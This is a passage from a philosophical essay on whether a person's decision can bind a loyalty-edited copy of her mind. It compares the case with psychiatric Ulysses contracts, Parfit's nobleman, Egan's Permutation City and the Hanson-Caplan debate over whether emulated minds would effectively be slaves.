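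Parfit extended the idea to intentions. Ordinarily we can intend only our own actions. A man can ask his sister to post a letter, but he cannot intend her action. Someone about to divide could have a quasi-intention, which is like an intention except that another person may carry it out. A quasi-intention could give different successors different tasks. Monday's plan was roughly of this kind, with one successor to stay at home and another to work. Both inherit the whole plan, and each then finds out which part is theirs.

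Someone who correctly inherits a decision may seem to have everything that matters about having made it. A man who decides on Monday to paint the kitchen can wake on Tuesday still intending to, and get out the ladder without deciding again. If reductionists are right, only memories, intentions and other such connections link him to the man who decided on Monday, and a copy made overnight would have nearly all of them. It is then unclear why the kitchen would be his project and not the copy's.

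This argument is strong for the kitchen but weaker for loyalty. On Monday Ines decided to have a mind made that would spend its days serving somebody, and by Thursday the technicians have carried out that decision. So the copy quasi-remembers choosing to have a servant, but it has inherited no unfinished intention to be one. Its reasons have changed too. The copy remembers liking the plan partly because Ines would keep her evenings, but those evenings are no longer its own. If a man decides to paint his kitchen because guests are coming and then hears that they have cancelled, he may reasonably reconsider, and nobody would accuse him of breaking his word. The copy is in a similar position from the moment it wakes. Its inheritance gives it a reason to make up its own mind, and an edit that makes this harder takes away some of the inheritance's value.

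### Answering for an earlier self

Sebo's account of how we answer for our own pasts does not require us to settle questions of identity either. He supposes that each agent lasts only a few seconds, and argues that we would still answer for most of what we did, for the same reasons that different people answer for one another. People who build a house at different times, one paying for it and another laying the foundations, can form a collective agent if each acts partly because she intends that they build it together. Each is then complicit in what the group does. In the same way, people's present selves become complicit in what their past selves did by carrying on the same projects. Psychological continuity makes this cooperation easy, but on Sebo's account the complicity comes from the cooperation itself.

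On this model, neither Ines nor the copy directly made Monday's decision, but each can join in it afterwards, Ines by accepting the work and the copy by doing it. The copy wasn't there on Monday and can share the decision only through what it does from Thursday on. A copy that woke unedited and refused would have no share in it, however well it remembered the plan.

The edit makes this way of joining in less convincing. Sebo compares selves to American presidential administrations, each of which has a few years in office and has to continue most of what it finds, and so becomes complicit in what earlier administrations did. A maverick self could break with its past, as a maverick president could break with earlier administrations. The technicians have made this harder for the copy, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of where it stands than an ordinary person's would be.

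Sebo also accepts that people can become liable for acts they took no part in. A president may have to apologise for a predecessor's war because she took on the office. But she ran for that office, whereas the copy woke up already in its post. People who profit from a wrong may also owe something for it, as when a woman inherits money and learns that her parents made it by selling drugs. If Monday's plan was wrong, this principle applies mainly to Ines, who benefits from it.

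We can criticise people for what they would have done. If identical twins both drive home drunk and only one kills a child, Sebo thinks we may criticise the other for having the same disposition. Similarly, the copy may be disposed to order the edit had it been in Ines's place, and we may think worse of it for that. But this doesn't mean the copy ordered its own loyalty, just as the second twin's disposition doesn't mean he killed anyone.

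The comparison with administrations no longer fits after Thursday, because Ines and the copy hold office at the same time and one of them works for the other. They are more like two states formed from a divided country, and such states may dispute which of the old treaties bind them. A settlement that gave one state all the duties and the other all the benefits would be strange.

### One decision and a thousand copies

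Suppose the technicians start a thousand minds from Wednesday's file. Each quasi-remembers Monday equally accurately, so if one copy inherits the decision, they all do. One afternoon's thought would then account for the lifelong loyalty of a thousand minds.

The same problem arises for guilt. If Ines had robbed a bank on Monday, and guilt required identity and identity could not survive branching, she could escape punishment by having herself copied. Noonan points out that where people could easily divide, a law that punished only the doer would be of little use, because wrongdoers could divide before being punished. If her successors each had a share of the guilt, she could cut her sentence a thousandfold by making enough copies. If each had all of it, making a thousand copies would lead to a thousand and one full sentences for one robbery. Walker argues that criminal punishment gives us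 good moral reasons to prefer accounts on which persons can branch.

Jacob Ross has argued that no account of identity can deal with division without violating some ordinary moral conviction. Noonan retells his case of Clive, who has known nothing but torture. One operation would leave a single successor, who would be tortured for ten more years. Another would divide Clive into two people, one tortured for ten years and the other for nine, with a coin toss deciding who suffers longer. Ross says that on Lewis's view Clive can expect nine and a half years of torture if he divides, so it is in his interest to divide, although the only effect is to add a second victim. Noonan replies that no single person has that expectation, because if the division is going to happen, two people are choosing, and neither can yet think about itself alone.

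Suppose Ines's projects need twenty years of work. One copy would have to do all of it, while a thousand copies could finish in about a week. But if the edit lasts longer than the work, a thousand minds will go on wanting to serve her instead of one. By the same arithmetic, Ines may feel that she asks less of "herself" with every copy she adds, but Noonan's reply applies here too, since nobody can receive the average.

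If a person can branch into several successors, it is natural to say that each successor bears all of the original's guilt and, by analogy, that each copy has fully consented to its own loyalty. The other copies do not weaken any one copy's connection with the original, so a copy with a good claim to have chosen its loyalty would keep that claim however many others there were. The existence of many copies therefore does not refute the view that copies inherit the original's decisions.

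However, the reasons for letting guilt pass to every successor do not apply to consent. The bank has a claim against whoever robbed it, and it would be unfair if the robber could cancel that claim by copying herself. If consent did not pass to the copies, Ines would have to ask them for theirs, but nobody would lose anything they were owed.

Guilt also concerns a past act, whereas consent has to cover a burden that grows with the number of copies, even though the thinking behind the consent stays the same. On Lewis's view, a thousand and one people agreed to the plan on Monday. But they did so in one train of thought and would all have missed anything Ines overlooked, so their agreement is no better evidence that the plan was fair than one person's would be.

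Ines would not have to live with the result of the decision, which was a reason not to leave it to her alone even when there was only one copy. That reason is stronger with a thousand copies, because she can commit any number of lives without changing her own.

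## Whether binding a later self also binds a copy

People sometimes make commitments that bind them even if they later change their minds. A drinker who gave up her car keys can hardly complain if her friend won't return them at midnight. If people could bind their copies in the same way, Ines's decision on Monday could bind her copy even after the copy had come to want something else.

Suppose the technicians made only a mild edit, and after a month the copy tells Ines that it wants to stop. She points to the decision they both remember. Whether she may hold the copy to that decision depends on what justifies holding anyone to an earlier choice after they change their mind.

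### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. He begs when he hears the song, but the crew row on and untie him once the danger is past.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment, or binding oneself. Roughly, a person binds himself when he does something at one time to make it more likely that he will act in a certain way later. To distinguish this from merely making up one's mind, Elster adds that the earlier act must set something going in the outside world and must be easier than the later act would have been without it. Ulysses could not have resisted the song by willpower, but he could easily order his crew beforehand to tie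 him to the mast.

Monday's decision seems to meet these conditions. Ines set the technicians to work, and instructing them took much less effort than devoting a year to her projects would have. However, Elster is describing one person who acts at two times, and he later became more careful about extending the idea. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he doubts the common description of a constitution as a society binding itself, because the people who write one are often trying to bind somebody else. Even Ulysses's plan relied on other men to row while he listened to the song. We might likewise doubt Ines's description of her plan, since she may also be binding somebody else.

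A loyalty edit also differs from the rope that bound Ulysses, which left him wanting to go to the Sirens and able to say so. A thoroughly edited copy would never protest, so neither its silence nor its approval would be good evidence that it is autonomous.

### Directives in psychiatry

The closest real practice is the self-binding directive, also known as a Ulysses contract, which lets people consent in advance to compulsory care in a future mental health crisis (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). It suits conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which people may temporarily lose the capacity to decide about treatment.

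Suppose that Joris, a Dutch teacher with bipolar disorder, has twice spent his family's savings while manic. According to a fact sheet from Fivoor, a Dutch care provider, a patient like him should specify in a directive which kinds of compulsory care staff may use and for how long, when they may start and must stop, whom they may contact, and how long the directive is valid. While well, Joris might write that if his wife sees him sleeping three hours a night and ordering furniture, the hospital should admit him for up to three weeks, even if he resists.

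Joris can choose the trigger, which matters because ordinary compulsory care often comes too late. Matthé Scholten, an ethicist at Ruhr University Bochum (2023), says that people often do social and financial damage they later regret before they meet the threshold for compulsory treatment, a risk of significant harm to health. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that the hospital could not have admitted them without a directive, because they never became dangerous enough.

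According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a member of the treatment team signs the directive along with Joris, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which he wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. Under the original rules, published in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2006), the patient and two psychiatrists signed, and a directive lasted a year and could be renewed.

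A new law replaced those rules in January 2020, and enforcement under it involves a court. The Dutch government has since published a draft amendment for consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl. Under the draft, a public prosecutor preparing a request to the court gives any directive to a medical director, who passes it to a psychiatrist. That psychiatrist must not have treated the patient for at least a year. Van Melle and colleagues report that few people complete directives and that professionals rarely provide compulsory care based on them, which they attribute partly to the complicated procedure. Germany makes ordinary advance directives binding in psychiatry but has no explicit rules for self-binding ones.

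Many people who might use self-binding directives like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents with the diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought it a good idea for people's advance care plans to hold even if they no longer agreed with them during an episode of illness. The researchers studied the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of the 463 in favour, 411 said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Of the 65 against, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

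Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, so it may have attracted people who already liked planning ahead. The question also specified an episode of illness. Someone who doesn't want a manic episode to undo her plans may still want to be free to change her mind when she is well.

### Whose judgement was better

One reason to enforce Joris's directive is that his judgment was better when he wrote it. In March he had slept, knew his own history and had talked the plan over with his wife and his psychiatrist. In October he is manic and thinks the furniture is an investment.

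Ines was also well informed on Monday and took her time. But after a month the copy knows what she knew then, and it also knows what the work is like. Its thinking isn't impaired the way mania impairs Joris's. So if the better judgement should prevail, the copy's should prevail over the one Ines made on Monday.

Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that people can rationally choose a transformative experience even if the person who chooses it is not the person it will transform. Ines's decision on Monday may therefore have been rational, even though someone else would live with the result. But that does not give it priority over a later, equally rational decision by the mind that does the work.

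### Where the refusal comes from

Most supporters in the survey explained their support by saying that illness distorts their thinking. Mania produces Joris's refusal in October, and he will probably disown it when he recovers. The edit has interfered with the copy's mind too, but it pushes the copy towards staying, so when the copy says that it wants to stop, it says so in spite of the edit. If we discount choices that an outside influence has produced, we should discount the copy's enthusiasm before its refusal.

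Ines might reply that boredom and resentment also distort judgement, and that she foresaw both. This is true, but we let bored and resentful people resign. Their judgement would have to be much worse before we could justify making them stay.

Another reason to enforce a directive is that it serves a person's settled values. Van Melle and colleagues mention that people in a manic or psychotic episode sometimes do harm that conflicts with their deeply held values. Joris cares about his family's security, but for a few weeks a year he behaves as if he did not. The copy's settled values are those in Tuesday's file, which include Ines's projects as well as her friends and evenings. If we treated the copy as psychiatrists treat Joris, we would regard the edit as the disturbance, and a directive might instruct the technicians to reverse it.

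Ines could have a better case if her history were different. Suppose that for years she had dropped her projects every winter for some new enthusiasm and bitterly regretted it every spring. An edit that only weakened these enthusiasms would protect something she had long cared about, and a copy with the same failing might be glad of it. But this would be an equally good reason to edit Ines herself, and she chose to remain as she was.

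Joris can also judge the arrangement afterwards. By Christmas he is well, and he can thank his wife or tell her never to do it again. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. The people who override Joris in October are relying partly on the prospect that he will agree with them later.

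Nobody can expect a verdict like Joris's from the copy, because it will not turn back into Ines. Ines can approve of the arrangement repeatedly, but she hasn't been through it. To get such a verdict, the technicians would have to reverse the edit and ask the copy what it thought of the past month.

### When the later self is competent

Enforcement is hardest to justify when the later self is competent to refuse. This can happen in psychiatry because directives are meant to work in the first days of an episode, when Joris may still understand his situation well enough to make a valid decision about treatment. According to Gergel and colleagues, the main concern about directives is how to be sure that the person's capacity is impaired when others intervene. In the 1980s the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected to Ulysses contracts partly because psychiatrists could use them to confine people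 whom the law would otherwise leave free.

Ronald Dworkin defended precedent autonomy, a person's right to have her earlier competent decisions respected after she has lost the capacity to make new ones. If she is still competent and changes her mind, he regards her new decision as a fresh exercise of autonomy that replaces the old one. On this view, a competent copy that changes its mind can resign despite the original's consent.

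John Davis disagreed in a 2008 article on how to justify enforcing a Ulysses contract when Ulysses is competent to refuse. He argued that doctors respect people's autonomy by helping them shape their circumstances over time, since they are the ones who will live through the consequences. Giving people what they want at the moment, or obeying past wishes because they are past, is not enough. If Joris's doctors enforce his directive, he will have more control over whether he still has his savings next year.

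Davis's argument looks the most promising for Ines, because it doesn't require the later self to be impaired. But it does require that the person who is restricted also lives with the results. If Ines holds the copy to Monday's plan, she gains control over how her projects turn out, while the copy loses control over its days. Some philosophers would say that Ines and the copy are one person in two places, shaping her life as a whole. Even then, the benefits would go to the part of that life that the copy doesn't share.

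The argument would work better if the rewards came back to the copy. Suppose Monday's plan required the copy to spend one month a year on Ines's dullest work and in return gave it eleven months to do as it liked. If the copy wanted to quit in the second week of the dull month, Davis could say that holding it to the plan would help it shape its own year. He could not say this if the copy worked all twelve months so that Ines could have her evenings free.

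### The identity objection and the Russian nobleman

Advance directives also face the general objection that the person who signed one may not be the person on whom doctors later enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) quotes a similar observation by Locke, that human law does not punish "the mad man for the sober man's actions", or the other way round. If the law is right to treat them as two people, it is hard to see how the sober man's signature can bind the mad man.

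Dresser objected that if severe dementia destroys enough of a patient's psychology, the person who signed the advance directive may no longer exist, and doctors who follow it are carrying out a different person's wishes. Allen Buchanan replied that a change great enough to end one person's existence will usually leave a patient who is no longer a person at all. In that case, the directive does not let one person rule another. David DeGrazia, an animalist, replied that the patient is the same animal that signed the directive, however little it remembers.

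Ines can't use either reply. The copy is as much a person as she is, so she can't say that nobody is there to object. And animalists don't count the copy as the person who decided on Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that DeGrazia defends animalism partly by saying that it causes much less trouble for our ordinary practices than we might think "in the world as we know it". That part of his defense doesn't cover copying, which isn't possible in the world as we know it.

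The objection is weaker in one respect against Ines's plan. Dresser was concerned about patients who had lost most of their memories and character, and the copy has lost hardly any. If the copy is a different person, it is because Ines is alive too, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that.

Parfit describes a Russian nobleman who keeps his memory but loses his ideals. As a young socialist, he will inherit great estates in several years, and he plans to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to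 revoke the document. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that this older man cannot release her from it.

The story shows how a decision could keep its authority after the person who made it has changed his mind. But the young man's plan seems to require the older man to be both a different person and the same person. If he is a different person, he has no authority to release the wife, but it is unclear what right the young man had to give away a stranger's inheritance. If he is the same person, the young man was entitled to give away the land, but the older man seems entitled to reconsider.

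Ines has the same difficulty. If the copy is the person who decided on Monday, the decision was its own, and it may change its mind as people ordinarily do. If it is someone else, she had no right to decide for it. Her case differs from that of soldiers and borrowers, who cannot cancel their commitments whenever they like because they made promises to an army or a bank that can hold them to their word. On Monday, Ines made her promise only to herself, and such a promise is easy to get out of because the person who made it can also waive it.

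### Release

Even if Ines could overcome this difficulty and bind the copy, she could presumably release it. If the copy owes her its service, she can waive that obligation, as anyone owed a service can. In this respect the copy is better off than the nobleman's wife, who thinks that only a man who no longer exists could release her. The technicians could ask Ines on Thursday what she wants instead of guessing from the instructions she gave on Monday.

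But Ines's availability weakens the case for enforcement. The nobleman's document is the young man's only way of getting what he wanted. If Ines refuses to release the copy after a month, it is because she still wants the work. We should then treat her refusal as one living person's demand on another, and ask what she is offering in return.

If Ines has changed her mind, telling the copy may not be enough. Her words would end any obligation to her, but they would not undo the edit, and a copy that wants her projects to succeed might keep working on them. She could offer to have the technicians reverse the edit, but she could not simply order it, because the copy would now be awake and could refuse a second change to its mind. If it did refuse, the edit might be the reason. An independent adviser, or a short trial with the edit switched off, might help show whether the copy wanted to keep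 its loyalty.

The case is more awkward if Ines loses interest in her projects after twenty years and wants to close them down, while the edit has kept the copy as devoted as ever. She then resembles the older nobleman, and the copy is closer to the young one. If the technicians had promised on Monday to see the projects through whatever anybody said later, then by the nobleman's reasoning they should side with the copy, and Ines's Ulysses contract might bind her more than it binds the copy.

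Copies can also be bound without relying on an inherited decision. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, LoadBear is a fictional man whose brain was scanned after his death. His running copies publish terms on which anyone may start more of them. A new copy wakes with his memories up to his death and learns the terms from a script, so it does not remember agreeing to them. LoadBear expects it to comply for its own reasons. Whoever runs it can slow it down or delete it, and people will be more willing to keep copies of him if he has a record of keeping his word.

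In return, anyone who wants to edit a running copy must first get its permission or have a recognised third party confirm that the edit is necessary. A copy whose owner cuts it off from outside contact may regard itself as free to leave. The threat of deletion makes the terms harsh, but the new copy gets something from them and can tell when the other side has broken them.

### An original who locks the exit

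Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) provides a more detailed test. Egan imagines software simulations of people, which he calls Copies. Their situation is close to Ines's, and he works out what each side would say, though a novel is not evidence of how real copies would behave.

In June 2045 Paul Durham wakes in a simulated flat in Sydney and realises that he is the Copy. Every Copy can shut itself down with an emergency function. Durham has made four Copies before, and each quit within fifteen minutes of its own time. The fifth decides to quit too. He summons a parachute and pulls the release lever, which comes away in his hand. He finds a friendly note from his original in the pack. On the night after the scan, the original had concluded that he had been ambivalent all along. He could not afford another scan, so before waking the Copy he found someone to disable the exit.

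The Copy accepts that he chose to be a Copy, and remembers that no one forced or deceived him. But he is sure he would never have gone ahead without the exit as a last resort. He is also disgusted that the original removed it only once the Copy's future was no longer the original's own, and then passed this off as self-control.

Durham could defend himself with the arguments for psychiatric directives. He has wanted to do this research for ten years, and he has reason to think a Copy's first reaction is panic. Events partly support him. After showering, eating breakfast and going for a walk, the Copy no longer knows whether he wants to quit or to live indefinitely.

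But the Copy remembers accepting terms that included an exit. Durham removed the exit after the scan, so the Copy never decided to do without one. He therefore changed the terms for somebody who had already accepted different ones, rather than binding a later self. Ines does better here because she approved the edit before the scan.

Ines may share another of Durham's faults, however. Durham's Copy realises that, when he was supposedly preparing for a Copy's life, he had taken secret comfort in knowing he would also remain outside, and had never really accepted what would happen to the Copy. Ines also went into the scan expecting to go home, and her copy may remember that she gave less thought to its life than to her own.

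The Copy then starts to negotiate. He tells Durham, his original, that he will not be a guinea pig and will cooperate only as a colleague. He seems to think this is the only way to make the choice his own. Durham agrees at once that they are equals and want the same things, and the Copy replies, "Perhaps."

This gives some support to the view that a copy can come to own its role by accepting it after it wakes. But the Copy has very little bargaining power. He cannot leave, and Durham, the original, has cut off his calls to the outside world. Durham also re-ran the earlier Copies hundreds of times with altered surroundings, so this Copy expects that if he killed himself with a kitchen knife, Durham would restart the model without the knife. In the scene, Durham concedes that they are equals but does not restore the exit. If Ines's copy agreed to carry on under such conditions, its agreement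 would count for little.

According to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*, a later chapter reveals that the man in the simulated flat was the original all along, with his memories since the scan suppressed. If so, he could believe that someone else had bound him without being a Copy, and he could not have discovered that he was the original by examining his memory or his anger. He would still have had reason to object to a locked exit, because the experiment he remembered agreeing to had an open one.

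### A lock that opens after a day

With a few changes, Durham's plan would make a reasonable Ulysses contract. Suppose that before the scan, knowing that four Copies had quit in a panic, he had decided to lock the next one's exit for its first day only. The Copy would remember deciding on the lock. The panic would be temporary, and Durham would have good evidence that it was coming. Once it passed, the Copy could judge the arrangement for itself, as Joris does at Christmas, and leave if it wanted to.

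Someone other than the original should control the lock, because the original wants the experiment to continue. In the Netherlands, a court has to authorise Joris's compulsory care, even though his wife and doctors presumably mean well. The original should also bear some of the cost, perhaps by paying for the Copy to live as it likes afterwards. Otherwise he might choose a longer lock than he would accept for himself.

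Ines could meet the same conditions. She could order a mild edit to carry the copy through the discouragement of its first days, and have the technicians remove it automatically after a week. An independent person could then explain to the copy how it came to be there and ask whether it wanted to stay, with a share of whatever the projects earned. If it stayed, it would be because of the decision it had just made, and if it left, Ines would have no more right to call it back than the hospital has to keep Joris once he is well.

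## What the original agreed to, and when the loyalty was added

On Monday Ines approved a plan that she might have summed up as "my copy will serve me". She agreed to be served, but she may never have agreed to serve, which is what the copy spends its days doing. The difference is easy to miss because the copy inherits her thought word for word. But when the copy thinks "my copy will serve me", "me" refers to the copy, so if both of them held to the thought, each would expect the other to serve.

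A man of sixty who votes to bring back conscription, and is then called up because of a clerk's mistake, may be in a similar position. He supported the policy but never volunteered.

Suppose the technicians skip Wednesday's work and start the file as it was on Tuesday. This exact copy of Ines remembers the plan and still thinks the projects are worthwhile. It also has her ordinary concern for herself, now directed at itself, so it would like to see its friends and would rather somebody else filled in the grant forms. It would notice at once that it remembers endorsing a copy's loyalty but isn't loyal itself. Ines's approval could authorise the technicians to add that loyalty, but people will authorise many things for others that they would refuse for themselves.

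### Agreeing without knowing which one you will be

Ines could have made a fairer decision by agreeing to let a coin toss settle the roles after the scan. If it came up heads, the technicians would edit the file and the copy would do the work. If it came up tails, they would edit Ines, and she would work while an unedited copy had her evenings and her friends. She would then have had to think about the servant's life as one she might lead. When two children share a cake, one cuts it and the other chooses a slice, but on Monday Ines both defined the two roles and chose her own.

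She might try to get the same effect without a coin by lying in the scanner and telling herself that she could wake up in either place. Whether that thought makes sense depends on one's account of identity. An animalist would say that she is certain to get up from the table and go home, so she is risking nothing. If a coin toss could send the woman on the table to work, even an animalist would agree that she is taking a risk.

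Ines might accept a coin toss that gave her an even chance of a year's service and an even chance of a year's help, and still hate the service if she lost. She would have less to complain about because the bet was fair, but that wouldn't make her want to do the work. And if the copy is a new person, the toss would have given it a fair chance of the better life, which is more than Ines gave it, but it still wouldn't have consented to the toss.

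The economist Robin Hanson describes something close to this in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines an economy in which most workers are "ems", short for emulations, computer models of particular human brains. An em with an established job usually has to approve the creation of a new copy, and can first ask what work the copy would do, where it would live and who its friends would be. It approves a description of all the roles that will result, and Hanson thinks it should be ready to take on any of them. After the copying, each em learns which role it has. Typically one carries on as before and the others start something new.

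If an em took the procedure seriously and then finds itself in the new job, it remembers accepting that job for itself. Hanson also expects ems that can veto copies to feel more ownership of their existence. Ines's copy remembers approving its own creation, so it might feel some of that ownership, but it would also remember expecting to be the one at home.

In Hanson's procedure, the willingness has to be there before the copying, and nobody edits the new em to create it. He assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, apart from a limited set of tweaks. His ems are also better informed than Ines, who has never seen anyone do what her copy will do. They can watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs and see what their own lives would be like.

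However, some ems agree under pressure, so their agreement carries less weight. An employer may wake an archived copy, offer it work, and retire or end it if it refuses, under terms the copy accepted earlier.

Experience may also mislead ems about which role they will get. In Hanson's economy, most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start in the morning and retire or end by the close of the day. Ems regard a spur's day as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember. An em that has made a spur every morning for a year therefore remembers being the one who carried on each time. When it approves the next spur, its memories suggest that it will carry on again, and the spur wakes up with the same memories. So an em can sincerely accept either role and still not expect to get the worse one.

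### Originals chosen because they agree

We also learn less from an endorsement if somebody picked the original for being willing to give it. Suppose a firm offers ten thousand people the chance to be copied into a life of service, and only one accepts. The firm scans her and starts a million copies. All of them remember agreeing, freely and sincerely, to terms that the other 9,999 people turned down.

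In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve. If they did, Hanson could not predict how ems would live by looking at ordinary people. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that we can't determine this from any simple academic theory.

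In a later post, Caplan argues that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, and the law would follow them.
2. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what the copies would wake up to, and with no moral or legal barriers they would decide out of self-interest.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is that one doesn't know how much the worker can do, and this reason is weaker when one can pick docile people in advance.
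4. Cheap copying would remove the ignorance. An employer could start a few dozen copies, make them work for their lives, and hold all later copies to the results.
5. Nothing would be likely to loosen this control later, because owners would have bred ems for docility.

Caplan adds that he doubts ems would be conscious, in which case he thinks this would be a very good outcome for humans.

Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, answers that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thinks some of this history is wrong, but Hanson's main reply doesn't rest on the figures. Hanson argues that owners who control everything a worker does get good results mainly from simple work, and that most em jobs would be complex ones in which motivation matters. Caplan, in *Robin's Turing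 Test*, answers that docile slaves cost less because nobody has to frighten them. Owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and he thinks brain emulation would make slaves docile faster.

Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he writes that either the first people scanned expect decent treatment as ems, or somebody kills them against their will. A volunteer for such a scan cannot plan to stay at home while a copy does the work, so she is agreeing to a life she expects to lead herself. Ines's scan was harmless, so she could agree to a worse life for her copy than she would accept for herself.

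Hanson and Caplan are both forecasting an economy that may never exist. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says he was careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved even one productive em, copies of it could fill every slave's job. An employer needs only one willing person to copy, so the supply of willing people hardly limits what the employer can do.

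Selecting an agreeable person to copy undermines the claim that the copy's motives are its own less than editing the copy does. The woman who accepted the firm's offer became agreeable through her upbringing and her own choices, and the scan added nothing to her character. If she was autonomous in her willingness to serve, anyone who thinks her copies inherit her past should accept that they are too. Bales could still object that the firm chose her character as it might have chosen a tool. But selection makes her agreement, and her copies' memory of it, very poor evidence that the terms are fair.

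Ines could do the same thing with her own mind. She could start twenty unedited copies, each on a slightly different morning, and ask each one to work for her. If nineteen refuse, she shuts them down, and the twentieth agrees, then its agreement is real, given while awake and without any edit, but we would still want to know about the nineteen refusals.

### Five copies

It also matters when somebody adds the loyalty. The unedited copy is the simplest case. If it thinks the matter over on Thursday and offers to help for six months, it has made its own decision, and hardly anyone would deny that.

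Alternatively, Ines could have the technicians edit her first, live with the change for a year and, if it suits her, have them copy her as she then is. This would answer the complaint that she left her own brain alone, and she would know something about the life she was choosing for her copy. But the technicians could not give her quite the same edit. If they made her want to serve herself, her copy would wake up wanting to serve itself. They would have to make her devoted to the projects, or to the woman who lives at Ines's address. Ines is that woman for the whole year, so deferring to her would just mean doing what Ines herself wants. She would learn what it's like to put the projects first, but very little about taking instructions from someone else. She would learn more about that by spending a year on a colleague's projects.

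In the original story, the technicians edit the file before any mind starts from it. In a variant, they start the copy unedited at nine in the morning. It hears what its job is, thinks about it, and refuses at noon. Ines reminds it of Monday's decision, then has the technicians pause it and make the edit. By two o'clock it is hard at work.

Philosophers often explain what is wrong with manipulation by pointing to the capacities it bypasses. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists, as examples, the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. The copy spent the morning using these capacities. Monday's decision cannot make up for overriding what it concluded, because by noon the copy had either withdrawn that decision or never made it.

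Ines might try to avoid editing a running mind by shutting down the copy that refused and starting Wednesday's edited file in its place. The mind that wakes up has never refused anything. But under the terms LoadBear publishes for his copies, returning one to an earlier saved state is much the same as deleting it, and requires that copy's prior consent. Ines would still have wronged the copy she shut down, though not the one now at work.

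If the technicians edit the copy that refused and also erase its memory of that morning, they get the same mind they would have got from Wednesday's file. Anyone who judges autonomy only by the present mind must then treat the two cases alike. If they leave the memory in place, the copy remembers refusing work it now loves. Matheson's ideal narrator would find that awkward to explain, so on his view the copy has a weaker claim to own its loyalty. A technician who wanted the copy to own its loyalty would therefore have a reason to delete its memory of refusing, which makes his view hard to accept as an account of self-government.

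People who hold such views have a partial reply. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* suggests that a theory of blame with no historical condition can explain why a sudden reversal of values might make someone less blameworthy. It also suggests explaining away the intuition that the reversal removes all blame. This reply may help when traces of the old values remain, but not when the technicians have removed them all.

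In the last case, Ines never heard of the plan. Somebody scans her, edits the file to add the loyalty, and plants a false memory of Monday's decision to explain it. A subtler deceiver might plant only the memory, since a conscientious mind that believes it gave its word may do the work out of duty, without any new desire.

Mele discusses an implanted belief that seems harmless. Phil is a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to feel that Phil isn't responsible for the good deed. But Phil would have helped without the implanted belief, whereas the deceived copy is working only because of the false memory and would stop if it learnt the truth,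 so its service is not its own.

| How the copy came to serve | If Ines's choice counts as the copy's own | If Ines chose for someone else | If the copy's present mind decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits anything, and the copy agrees to help | Autonomous, because it is carrying on a plan it was free to drop | Autonomous, because it made the decision itself | Autonomous, if it stands behind the help it gives |
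| Ines edits herself, lives with the loyalty, then has herself copied | Autonomous, with a stronger claim than any other edited copy, because she tried the loyalty and kept it | Doubtful. Nobody altered the copy on the way, but Ines still had it made for her own use | Depends on the copy, though a year of memories and plans built on the loyalty helps |
| Technicians edit the file before the copy wakes | Autonomous to the extent that the copy is still connected with Monday's Ines | Not autonomous in its loyalty, at least if it can't give the loyalty up, because she shaped its desires for her own ends | Autonomous, if it is wholehearted or the loyalty fits the rest of its mind |
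| The copy wakes, refuses, and technicians then edit it | Not autonomous, because it had withdrawn its decision | Not autonomous, because they overrode its own decision | Can be autonomous for Frankfurt. For Matheson its claim is weaker, unless they erased the refusal |
| Somebody adds the loyalty and fakes the memory of deciding | Not autonomous, because it has no decision to inherit | Not autonomous, because somebody shaped its desires and then lied to it | Can be autonomous for Frankfurt and Matheson. On Christman's later test it would probably not be, once it had an adequate account of its past |

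Only the first column of verdicts supports the idea that a real decision on Monday must be worth more than a faked one. On the view that Ines chose for someone else, the copy had no say in its loyalty whether the decision was real or faked, though the faked memory adds a lie.

### Mele's condition, clause by clause

Mele has a more exact test for manipulation, which he calls NFMR. It is a sufficient condition, so anyone who meets all of it is neither acting freely nor morally responsible, while someone who doesn't meet it may be either. It has four clauses:

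1. For years, until the manipulators got to him, the person's values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do this kind of thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those values.
3. A very recent manipulation suddenly and radically changed his values, so that doing it now attracts him. He did not consent to the manipulation and is not responsible for it.
4. The change ensures one of two things. Either he can still do otherwise, but only because of values that also came from the manipulation and are radically unlike the ones it erased, or his new values leave him at least as unable to do otherwise as Luther was to recant.

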